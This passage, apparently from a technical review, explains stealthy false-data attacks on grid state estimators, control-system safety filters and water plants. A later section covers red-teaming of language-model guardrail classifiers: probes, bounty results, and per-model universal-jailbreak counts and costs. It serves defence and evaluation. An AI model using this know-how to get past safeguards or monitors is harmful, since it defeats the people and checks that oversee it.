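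Five years later, a group that included two of the same researchers found the attack harder still. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated attacks on a synthetic 2,000-bus model of the Texas grid run under the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any one line or generator must not overload the others. This rule keeps lines well below their limits in normal operation. The simulated attacker knew the control centre's scheduling program in detail but still couldn't overload a line while the grid was intact.

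The attacker could make the grid less secure than it appeared. For 8 of the 25 lines the researchers targeted, the false data led to a schedule under which the line would overload if one particular other line failed. Most of these overloads were under 10%, which leaves staff time to react before the line heats up and disconnects. One attack required control of readings across more than 800 buses. The attacker also has to wait for the other line to fail or make it fail.

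This is good evidence that false readings alone are an inefficient way to black out a well-run grid, but weaker evidence about a grid under strain. A grid that has lost several lines in a storm may be more like the 2015 simulation, with its halved ratings, than the synthetic Texas grid in normal operation. Both studies cover only overloads, and other researchers have shown that false readings can also distort electricity prices.

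A control centre can compare estimated demand at each bus with its forecast and investigate large differences. Chu and colleagues found that an attacker who keeps the apparent shift in demand small has to control more of the grid. In the test by Teixeira and colleagues, warnings from the program that simulates equipment failures rose from 2 to 27 as the hidden error grew to 150 MW. Staff would have seen those warnings but might have responded to an emergency that didn't exist.

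### Which meters to protect

An attacker cannot hide a false state from the test if the meters they cannot tamper with determine the state on their own. Any false state then contradicts at least one of those meters' readings, and the contradiction appears in the residual. If those meters do not determine the state, at least two states fit all their readings, and the attacker can falsify the other meters to match the wrong one.

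The condition sets a minimum number of meters to protect. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks on Power System State* (2013) points out that a unique estimate needs at least n meters, so the defender must protect at least n. Kundur, in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, presents the same limit from the attacker's side, showing that an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always make some hidden change. On the 300-bus grid that is 823 meters, so the operator needs at least 300 that nobody can falsify. Which meters are protected also matters, because a cluster at one end of the grid doesn't measure the other end.

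Checking the condition takes almost no extra work. Control centres already run observability analysis because meters fail and messages arrive late. The analysis finds out whether the available readings determine the grid's state. An operator can run it as if every meter in the threat statement had failed. If the grid is still observable, that attacker cannot make a perfectly hidden change.

The imaginary operator with 300 substations has 299 unknown angles to estimate. Its 40 separately keyed meters would be far too few if an attacker controlled all the others. But under the threat statement, the attacker controls only the 60 meters at the 12 substations that share a contractor's login, so the other 1,440 are assumed to be accurate. If the 12 substations are scattered, meters at neighbouring substations will probably be enough to determine their angles. If one of the 12 is surrounded entirely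 by others on the list, the operator may have only falsified readings from which to estimate its angle. The operator could then give one of the neighbours a different login, which is much cheaper than new hardware.

Full protection costs more because each protected reading needs a secure meter and an authenticated link to the control centre. Teixeira and colleagues note that all readings from a substation usually pass through one terminal unit, so the operator can secure them together, but an intruder can also falsify them together. When money is short, they suggest setting priorities by calculating, for each meter, the smallest number of readings that someone would have to falsify to hide a change there. In their test network this number varied widely, and some meters were already fully protected. Adding ordinary meters raised the number for the others, but changes there could still be hidden.

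Even when the condition is met, false readings can pass the test if their errors are small enough to stay below the threshold. If the operator protects exactly n meters, the failure of one makes undetectable false readings possible again. The calculation is also only valid if H is correct, so the operator has to protect the signals that report which switches are open.

### Synchronised phasor measurements

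A phasor measurement unit uses the GPS clock to time its voltage and current measurements, so it can report the voltage angle directly, which the control centre otherwise has to infer. According to Kekatos, these units take 30 readings a second, while conventional meters take one every four seconds.

Zhao and colleagues show that secure phasor units make false data in the conventional readings detectable if the units' readings alone can determine the grid's state and contain no bad data. This is the same condition as for protected meters. They relax it by adding short-term forecasts as extra readings and using an estimation method that gives outliers less influence. In simulations on 30-bus and 118-bus grids, their detector still worked when the secure measurements contained noise and errors.

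There are fewer units than meters because one unit can measure the voltage at its own bus and the currents on the lines leaving it, and the voltages at neighboring buses can be calculated from these. Placement studies find that 32 units can cover the standard 118-bus grid. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that average installed costs ranged from about $40,000 to $180,000 per unit across the projects it reviewed. At those prices, 32 units would cost about $1.3 million to $5.8 million. Many transmission operators already own some, so the extra cost may be lower.

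An attacker who can imitate the GPS signal can still shift a phasor unit's timing and so falsify the angles it reports. Unless the operator protects the unit's clock and data link, it reports faster than an ordinary meter but is also vulnerable to false data.

### Learned detectors

The remaining option is to train a model to detect false readings. This is attractive because it needs no new equipment in the field, but the false readings it can detect depend on what it measures.

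Many learned detectors measure consistency. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. It is trained on normal data, so it reconstructs normal readings well, and a poor reconstruction raises an alarm. Xiao and Weng argue that this is still the residual test, but with a learned version of the grid's equations instead of the written one. A consistency detector can still be useful where the operator's model of the grid is out of date, but false readings that describe a physically possible grid can pass it as well as the residual test.

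This argument does not apply to detectors that look at changes over time. A shift in demand from one suburb to another within a minute is suspicious even if the meter readings are all consistent. But these detectors need an unbroken sequence of readings, and an attacker who moves the estimate slowly may stay within the normal daily variation. Storms, switching operations and large factories also cause sudden changes, which can trigger false alarms. A detector that checks every four-second scan makes 21,600 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% would give staff about 22 false alarms daily, several times as many as the residual test in the earlier example.

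A high detection score therefore means little unless the operator knows what kind of false readings the test used. If the researchers added random errors to individual meters, the score shows only that the detector finds broken meters, which the residual test already does. A relevant test uses false readings that pass the residual test and were generated by a method absent from the training data. Researchers should also test the detector against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it, and report false positives from months of real operation, including days when the grid's layout changed.

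## Checking whether false readings can deceive a control system's safety filter

A safety filter recalculates the permitted actions many times a second and sends the result straight to a motor or a brake, so a false state estimate can cause a wrong action before anyone notices the error. Staff in a grid control centre, by contrast, have time to question a false estimate.

### How a control barrier function works

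The designer chooses a function h(x) of the machine's state x and defines the safe set as every state with h(x) ≥ 0. This set must exclude states from which harm is already unavoidable, like that of the speeding car two feet from the wall.

In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that a system stays inside such a set as long as h is not falling at the edge, where h = 0. A filter that enforced only this would do nothing until the machine reached the edge. A control barrier function applies a stronger condition everywhere in the set:

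rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that rises with h and equals zero when h is zero. This means h can fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly close to it, and not at all once it is at the edge. If α(h) = 2h, for example, h can shrink to about 14% of its value in one second, but it never becomes negative.

The function h qualifies only if the machine always has at least one action that meets this condition. The filter lets a requested action through unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that does.

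The guarantee is that a machine that starts in the safe set stays there, whatever its main controller requests. Engineers can therefore use an experimental neural network as the main controller and still have a proof of safety. But the proof applies to the true state, and the filter calculates h from only an estimate of it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) points out that a control barrier function requires exact knowledge of the true state, which real machines often lack.

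### A cart that must stop in time

Arnström and Teixeira use a system that amounts to a cart on a straight track. It must not pass position 0, and it can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared. Its position is x₁, which is negative before the limit, its speed is x₂ and its acceleration is u. The barrier function is

h = −2x₁ − x₂²

The condition h ≥ 0 is the stopping rule v² ≤ 2ad from the example of the car and the wall, with a equal to 1. With α(h) = 2h, the filter permits an acceleration only if

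−2x₂(1 + u) ≥ 4x₁ + 2x₂²

At position −1 and speed 1, the right-hand side is −2, so u can be at most 0, which means the cart may coast but not speed up. If false readings show the cart at −1.25, the right-hand side becomes −3 and the filter permits an acceleration of 0.5.

A defender can allow for a position error of up to 0.25 metres by always using the worst position within that range.

| True position | Estimated position | Allowance for error | Position used by the filter | Highest acceleration permitted at speed 1 |
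|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | None | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.25 | None | −1.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1.25 | 0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

The drawback appears in the last row, where the filter makes the cart brake at half force even though the readings are correct and coasting would be safe.

Without the allowance, a lasting error of 0.25 metres in effect moves the limit by 0.25 metres. The cart could cross the real limit at up to 0.7 metres per second and stop 0.25 metres beyond it. Speed errors matter slightly more in this example. If the cart is at −1 and its estimated speed is 1 but its true speed is 1.1, the highest safe acceleration is −0.28, compared with −0.2 for a position error of 0.1.

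Overestimating the safety quantity may compromise safety, while underestimating it only makes the filter more cautious. *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this difference to reduce the safety margin somewhat, since the designer needs to bound only the overestimate.

### What it takes to deactivate a filter

In the second row of the table the filter is deactivated in Arnström and Teixeira's sense, because it permits an acceleration that the rule forbids for the true state. Arnström and Teixeira make four assumptions about the attacker:

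- The attacker can change the sensor readings freely.
- The attacker knows how readings depend on the state, how strongly the estimate responds to them, and the alarm threshold.
- The attacker can calculate h for the current estimate.
- The attacker knows the current estimate.

Three of these assumptions are about what the attacker knows, and a careful defender accepts them for the same reasons that apply to a grid's layout. The assumption that the attacker can change the readings is about access, and a defender can do the most to rule it out, for instance by authenticating the link between the sensors and the estimator.

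In the simulation, the cart starts at rest 1.75 metres before the limit, and its controller keeps requesting full acceleration. Under attack, the cart passes the limit within three seconds, while the estimate is still inside the safe set and the residuals have not exceeded the alarm threshold. The filter still works when the false readings are random and also stay within the threshold. An attacker therefore has to push the estimate in a particular direction, and the defender can look for that.

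Arnström and Teixeira state that deactivating the filter is only a first step, because something must also request a dangerous action. In their simulation, that request came from the controller's constant demand for acceleration. If the controller is cautious, a deactivated filter might never cause an accident, but a controller that uses the same false estimate may make a dangerous request without any further tampering. In their data-driven follow-up, the requests came from an ordinary balancing controller, and the residuals showed a clear bias.

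### Checking the direction of the residuals

An ordinary anomaly detector checks only how large the residuals are. Natural noise should push the estimate towards danger about as often as towards safety, but an attacker who wants to deactivate the filter has to keep pushing the estimate towards apparent safety.

Arnström and Teixeira propose a second detector that scores each residual from −1 to 1 according to how strongly it moves the estimate towards the interior of the safe set. The detector averages the scores over a short period, a quarter of a second in their test, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, it detected the attack after about 0.2 seconds and raised no alarm for the random false readings.

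Adding the detector takes little extra computation, because the filter already calculates everything it needs. The test is weak, though, because the simulated attacker did not adapt to the new detector. The score is proportional to the push on the estimate, so a threshold of 0.9 still allows an attacker about nine-tenths of the full effect. A useful threshold would be much lower. How low it can be depends on how biased the residuals are in normal operation, which can't be judged from the simulation. A steady headwind or a worn brake could, like an attack, push residuals in one direction for a long time. A defender should record residuals from the real machine over weeks of normal use before choosing the threshold.

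### Damage below the alarm threshold

An attacker who knows a detector and stays below its threshold is never detected, so the detection rate is zero at every setting and comparing it with the false-positive rate is useless. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes measuring the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, and the expected time between false alarms. The time between false alarms means more to plant staff than a false-positive rate does.

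They show why this matters on a room-sized water treatment plant. A cumulative detector with a simple linear model caught every attack they first tried on the acidity control. They then designed attacks to stay below the detection threshold. Even with a more detailed linear model, these attacks could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, acidic enough to damage the plant's filtration membranes. With a complex nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but no model they tried could prevent it indefinitely.

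Most of the detectors in their survey were memoryless, meaning that they judge each residual by itself. The grid's bad-data test is memoryless in this sense. A cumulative detector keeps a running total of the residuals r:

new total = max(0, old total + |r| − b)

The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. The designer sets b slightly above the usual size of |r|, so that the total keeps returning to zero in normal operation.

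Suppose a memoryless detector on a tank's level sensor tolerates residuals of up to 10 millimetres. Over 60 readings, an attacker can introduce a total of 600 millimetres of residuals without an alarm. A cumulative detector that subtracts b = 2 millimetres at each reading and has a threshold of 30 millimetres allows at most 30 + 60 × 2 = 150 millimetres. Over a long attack, the maximum average residual approaches 2 millimetres per reading, whatever the threshold.

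Urbina and colleagues found the same pattern on a real tank. The plant closes the inlet when the measured level reaches 0.8 metres, and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so to cause an overflow an attacker has to make the reading fall 0.3 metres below the true level. With the memoryless detector, undetected attacks could spill water unless the threshold was low enough to cause very frequent false alarms. With the cumulative detector, a threshold that produced a false alarm about every 170 minutes prevented overflow in all 20 attacks, which lasted 40 minutes on average.

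The 170-minute figure is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. At that rate, a single tank would produce eight or nine false alarms a day, which the researchers consider tolerable but which may not be in a plant with hundreds of sensors. The ranking of the two detectors is better supported, because it also held in recorded data from a large US water utility and in simulations of grid frequency control, except at settings with a false alarm every few seconds.

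Comparing related sensors also helps. In the utility's data, an attacker could manipulate less without detection under a model of two closely correlated signals than under a model of one, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two. But an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant into any state while keeping the residuals normal, and neither kind of detector will raise an alarm.

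The defender can also use the deviation rate to work out how often somebody needs to check the machine by independent means. If a level reading can drift by 2 millimetres a minute without setting off an alarm, and a worker looks at a gauge on the tank once an hour, the tank needs at least 12 centimetres of spare height.

### Why a margin for ordinary error is too small

Designers usually base the allowance for estimation error on ordinary disturbances and sensor noise. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the error can become if an attacker replaces all the readings but stays below the alarm threshold. In its example, the bound was almost 16 times as large under attack (19.37) as in normal operation (1.22).

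They simulated a filter with each allowance. The filter that allowed for an error of 1.22 kept the system safe in normal operation, but the attack deactivated it and the system settled in an unsafe state. The filter that allowed for 19.37 kept the system safe in both cases. In this design the distance from the edge grows in proportion to the allowance, so staying safe under attack meant staying about 16 times as far away. A margin that large could prevent a robot in a warehouse aisle from moving at all. The researchers warn that it may hurt performance but do not measure the loss.

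Lowering the alarm threshold restricts the attacker, but it shrinks only part of the 19.37 bound. About 14.4 comes from the false readings and falls in proportion to the threshold. The other 5.0 comes from ordinary disturbances, which the estimator can no longer correct because it has lost its true readings. Even a threshold of zero would therefore leave a bound four times the normal one. Across 1,000 randomly generated systems, the researchers found that designers could often lower the threshold to 75% of the level that rules out false alarms without causing many false alarms. In the example, that would reduce the bound to about 15.8.

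Stafström and colleagues also redesigned the estimator to reduce the influence of false readings. This brought the two bounds closer together but usually increased the error in normal operation.

Their calculation assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy except that the attacker wants to stay undetected, so a designer can do it before anything is built. It gives a finite answer only for machines in which errors die away on their own. The cart isn't one of them, because an error in its speed keeps adding to the error in its position. No fixed allowance, including the 0.25 metres in the table, protects the cart from an attacker who controls all its readings for long enough. For machines like the cart, the researchers recommend first stabilising the machine with a local controller. That probably requires at least one sensor the attacker can't reach.

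### What robust filters cost

A robust filter is designed to keep the system safe despite a limited error in the state estimate. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested an early version on a Segway that estimated its state with an onboard camera. Later designs differ mainly in how they use the margin for estimation error.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two kinds of filter. Point-based filters check the safety condition at the estimated state and tighten it by a margin, but they tend to permit collisions as the error grows. Set-based filters accept only an action that is safe for every state within the error bound, as the cart's filter does in the table. This is easy on a track, because the worst position is always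 the one nearest the limit. A robot facing an obstacle, however, may not know which side of the obstacle's centre it is on. Steering left is then safe from some of its possible positions and unsafe from others, so a set-based filter may leave the robot no useful way forward. Set-based filters also need much more computation as the number of state variables grows.

Rober and colleagues combine the two. Their filter assumes the worst case for the part of the motion that does not depend on the chosen action, and uses the estimate for the part that does. It can then check, with little computation, whether the action is safe for every state within the bound. They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter with a smaller margin. The network was faster and less cautious than the original filter, but it has no formal guarantee. In a test, it guided a four-legged robot through an obstacle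 field despite position errors that made the robot collide when it used a standard filter. Those errors came from ordinary drift, so the test gives little evidence of how the network would perform against an attacker who chooses the errors.

A designer who can't state an error bound in advance might prefer the approach of Nanayakkara and colleagues. Their filter keeps the machine in the original safe set if the error is small, and in a somewhat larger set if it is not. The designer needs the bound only to calculate how much larger. This approach is reasonable if the original set already includes a safety margin, but poor if danger begins right at the set's edge.

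Their method can convert any control barrier function only if the actuators have no limits, but real actuators, such as brakes, have them. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles limited actuators and estimation error together. Its method keeps the estimated state inside a smaller set, chosen so that the true state is certain to be inside the original set. The machine can't use the space between the two sets.

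A proof that depends on an error bound holds only if the error stays within that bound. Stafström and colleagues' first filter was also robust, but it failed because its bound described errors in normal operation.

### Comparing sensors that an attacker must falsify separately

A filter can use the disagreement between sensors instead of allowing for a large error everywhere. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for a drone with two feeds of its position and velocity, which give eight measurements in all. The filter assumes that at most one measurement is false, which could be any of the eight. It leaves out each measurement in turn, finds the states that fit the other seven, and accepts only an action that is safe for every state found this way. When the sensors agree, the possible states lie close together, so the filter restricts the drone only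 slightly.

In flight tests, the researchers falsified one position measurement by freezing it, adding noise, scaling it down or shifting it. With an ordinary filter, the drone left its permitted square in every case except the added noise. The new filter kept it inside in all four cases, although its path became more cautious on one side when the reading was shifted. If no action was safe for every possible state, the drone received a command to stop and hover. Machines that can't hover, such as aeroplanes, need a different fallback.

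In these flights, Tan and colleagues used an exact copy of one sensor feed as the second feed, and falsified only one. Two real sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack, which would leave a wider range of possible states. The assumption that only one measurement is false also needs checking against the threat statement, since both feeds may travel over the same data link.

### A safety certificate for inverter voltage control

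Solar inverters on local power grids help keep the voltage steady. Each inverter measures the voltage at its own connection and adjusts its reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports voltage without delivering net energy. False voltage readings can make an inverter adjust in the wrong direction, and an attacker may also change its output directly.

*Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (Pantazis, Boelen and Chong, October 2026) presents a way to certify such a network in advance, rather than filter actions while it runs. The method is to look for a set of inverter states that no permitted combination of attacks and disturbances can push the network out of, then check that every customer's voltage and every inverter's output stay within their limits throughout that set.

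They found a certificate for a simulated network of five customers, where voltages had to stay within 5% of 230 volts. In a 20-second simulation with false readings and altered inverter outputs, the voltages stayed inside that range.

The certificate leaves the inverters' controls unchanged, so it does not reduce performance. Pantazis and colleagues did not measure how much performance an operator would lose by changing the controls of a network that fails the check. The certificate is valid only for attacks within the assumed bound, which was fairly tight for readings in the test. Apart from a component tied to the inverter's own output, an attacker could shift a voltage reading by only about 2 volts. An intruder with full control of a meter could report any voltage, so the operator would need a separate check that rejects larger errors. A network may be safe even if the method finds no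 certificate, because the method searches only for sets of one shape.

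## Testing a language model's guardrail classifiers against attackers who adapt

Engineers can calculate which false readings a bad-data test will miss, and often how far an undetected attacker can push a safety filter's estimate, but nobody can make such calculations for a guardrail classifier. It is a neural network that processes ordinary language, and no equation separates harmful wordings from harmless ones. Developers therefore have to test its robustness by red-teaming, which means getting people or programs to try to break it. The strength of a "no jailbreak found" result depends on who tried and for how long, since it could describe an afternoon's work by two interns or six months' work by a government laboratory.

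### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. The "constitution" is a list of written rules about what the model may and may not help with. The Decoder reported that Anthropic used the rules to generate synthetic training examples in various languages and styles, then trained the classifiers on them. A developer who changes a rule can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for examples from real users.

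The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt before the model answered, and the other read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. According to Perez and Sharma, the pair added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic, which made the system hard to use widely.

It was also structurally weak because the output classifier never saw the question. Some answers look innocent without the question, and red-teamers learned to exploit this.

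### Reading the whole exchange

Anthropic developed the 2026 design in three steps. It first replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes. This removed the weakness of judging the prompt and answer separately, but used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to read every answer.

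The second step added a first-stage classifier that was cheaper to run. It checked every exchange and passed suspicious ones to the better classifier, but couldn't refuse any itself. Its false alarms used extra computing time but users never noticed them, so it could pass on about 10% of traffic. The first stage still accounted for about 77% of the system's cost because it checked every exchange.

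The third step replaced the first stage with a linear probe. For each token, or word fragment, a language model calculates thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Perez and Sharma calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe also smooths its score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.

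If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of both scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second classifier.

Combining the probe with a separate classifier works well because they make different mistakes. On red-team data, their scores agreed less than the scores of two separate classifiers did. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, warns in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that defences reading the same activations may fail together. His warning is consistent with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic paired its probe with a classifier that has its own network. A developer who stacked two probes on one model would probably get much less independence.

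### What the 2026 figures show

Perez and Sharma compare four systems, starting with their own reconstruction of the 2025 design.

| System | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious bypasses found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
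| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is large and credible. If the reconstruction took about as much compute to run as the original, the final system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The system refused 0.05% of traffic, including requests it was right to refuse, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of traffic. On a service handling ten million exchanges a day, that means at most 5,000 wrong refusals a day. These won't fall evenly on users, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The new design also doesn't explain most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the reconstructed 2025 system already refused only 0.073%.

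A "serious bypass" in the table is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one bypass. If the final system were as easy to break as the 2025 design, a result at least this favourable would still occur about 15% of the time.

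The number of bypasses that got answers to all eight questions is more informative. Red-teamers found four against the 2025 design, one against the exchange classifier, and none against the two later systems. However, Perez and Sharma acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

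Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system, and the person who found its one serious bypass needed 30 hours. The total reflects how widely people searched, but the 30 hours is a better guide to how long a single capable attacker would need.

The team also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks. A test of the classifier alone would miss these bugs, so a developer needs to attack the complete system that customers use.

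### Fixed benchmarks

The easiest test to run is a fixed list of prompts. Every model gets the same prompts, so the test is good for comparing models and for noticing when an update has made one worse. Artificial Analysis builds its index largely this way, with four public evaluations, and counts refusals of harmless requests against a model, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

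MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has criticised existing jailbreak tests because organisations in effect test different sets of attacks under the same name and can't easily justify their coverage to an auditor. Version 0.5 of its own benchmark reports a "resilience gap", the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share when the same requests come with publicly known jailbreaks. This distinguishes a model that often answers plain requests unsafely from one that gives unsafe answers mainly when attacked.

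Developers can also train guardrails on public attacks. F5's *Adversarial poetry and the efficacy of AI guardrails* cites a study in which one of the best-scoring guardrail models detected about 91% of harmful prompts on public benchmarks but only 33.8% of adversarial prompts that were new to it. F5 sells security products and has a reason to stress such results, but a drop is to be expected when the benchmark prompts are public. Another model in the study hardly declined, though it started at only 56%.

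One remedy is to keep the test questions secret, as the security company Gray Swan does. This keeps them out of training data, but the attacks still aren't adapted to the defence.

### Bounties

A bounty pays outsiders for breaking a system, so it brings in ideas that the developer's own staff wouldn't have had. Anthropic ran a private bounty before announcing its 2025 classifiers. According to Perez and Sharma, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got detailed answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

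The first public bounty followed in February 2025 and had eight levels. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days using more than one technique, after all participants had together put in about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages. By the end, participants had held more than 300,000 chats, and one had found a universal jailbreak.

The two bounties took similar numbers of hours but had different outcomes. This may be entirely because they tested different versions of the classifier. But opening a test to the public also makes it more likely that an unusually good attacker will take part and defeat the classifier alone.

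In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of its defenses. For the later 2026 systems, the top reward was $35,000, more detailed answers earned more, and participants received sample questions with marking schemes. These changes are sensible improvements, but they make it harder to compare the newer systems with the older ones.

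The size of the reward also affects who takes part. Someone who wants a jailbreak to commit a crime won't report it for $35,000. Gleave thinks a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected models, and compares the resulting jailbreaks to zero-days, the unreported software flaws that attackers hoard and trade. Even well-meaning people may not report the jailbreaks they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about them. Gleave says FAR.AI reported similar findings to two developers. One treated the matter as an emergency, and the other said it wasn't on the roadmap.

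Timing how long the same skilled team takes to break each new model gives a more comparable measure. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that this time rose from about ten minutes to seven hours for some models. The institute had still broken every model it tried. The speaker credits the improvement to developers' effort and investment, and sees no evidence yet that models become harder to break mainly by becoming smarter.

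### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), published by FAR.AI, describes a test that is much larger than an ordinary benchmark but still static, meaning its attacks don't change in response to what the model does. The test combines 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

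Attackers sought help with 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals are technical requests that outside specialists reviewed, and the rest are less technical but more openly harmful.

Testing every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on at least half of eight goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. They called it universal only if it then worked on at least 75% of all 72 goals.

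| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. So a threat statement that gives the attacker's budget in dollars but not their experience leaves out something important.

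FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. In the report, an attack counts as universal if it works in a single domain, and neither search found a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $58 and $278 are also averages, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so ten near-copies of one trick count as ten and lower the average. Timm and colleagues correct for this in a second estimate, the expected cost of finding and confirming one jailbreak in a given domain. This is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the random search found no jailbreaks for either model. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, but they are still small sums for help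 with a chemical weapon.

Nobody broke those two models, so the $14,200 is a minimum calculated from a statistical rule rather than a measured cost. If 1,000 randomly drawn attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that kind would succeed. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need more than 330 tries on average, and multiplying that by the cost per try gives the minimum. If FAR.AI had tested twice as many attacks without success, the minimum would have roughly doubled with no change in the models. The figure mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI tested, and it applies only to an attacker who searches the same way.

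### Who marks the answers

Three automated evaluators checked whether each response in the FAR.AI test complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. People then labelled 600 responses for comparison. The evaluators wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

The misses matter because of the 75% threshold. If the evaluators miss 23.6% of successes, an attack that works every time scores about 76% and only just qualifies. In biology they missed 33%, so such an attack would score about 67% and fail. This probably isn't the main reason the random search found nothing in biology, because the evaluators also missed 27% in explosives, where a perfect attack should fail too, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks there for both of the weaker models. The misses are probably concentrated in borderline answers.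 Still, the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are more likely too low than too high.

Gleave's other explanation for biology is that developers started their safeguards there, partly because their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and that the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer than in chemistry. If he is right, the two companies know how to protect a domain but have not yet done it for the others. A good score in one domain is therefore no reason to skip testing the rest.

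### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the leaderboard together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that competitors already stop with publicly described methods. FAR.AI states explicitly that passing doesn't make a model secure.

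This is a reasonable way to use a static test. Failure is strong evidence because the attacks are well known and take little effort, and a buyer or regulator could fairly ask why a developer hadn't dealt with them. Passing is much weaker evidence. Fable 5, for example, passed only weeks after it was suspended over a bypass that other researchers had found.

To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers: separate filters on inputs and outputs, probes on the model's activations, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and training the model not to let users override its developer's instructions. If Gleave could keep only one layer, he would have the model reason before answering and monitor the transcript. In his experience, a jailbroken model usually still writes out the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it.

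The standard doesn't yet cover models that anyone can download. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tests the leading ones as they come out and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Anyone who runs such a model can also leave out any separate guardrail classifier.

The four models in the table have successors, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives November 2026 results for two of those successors. A single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts, because one successful attempt is a much weaker result than a universal jailbreak. At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 50 independent attempts.

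### Attackers who adapt

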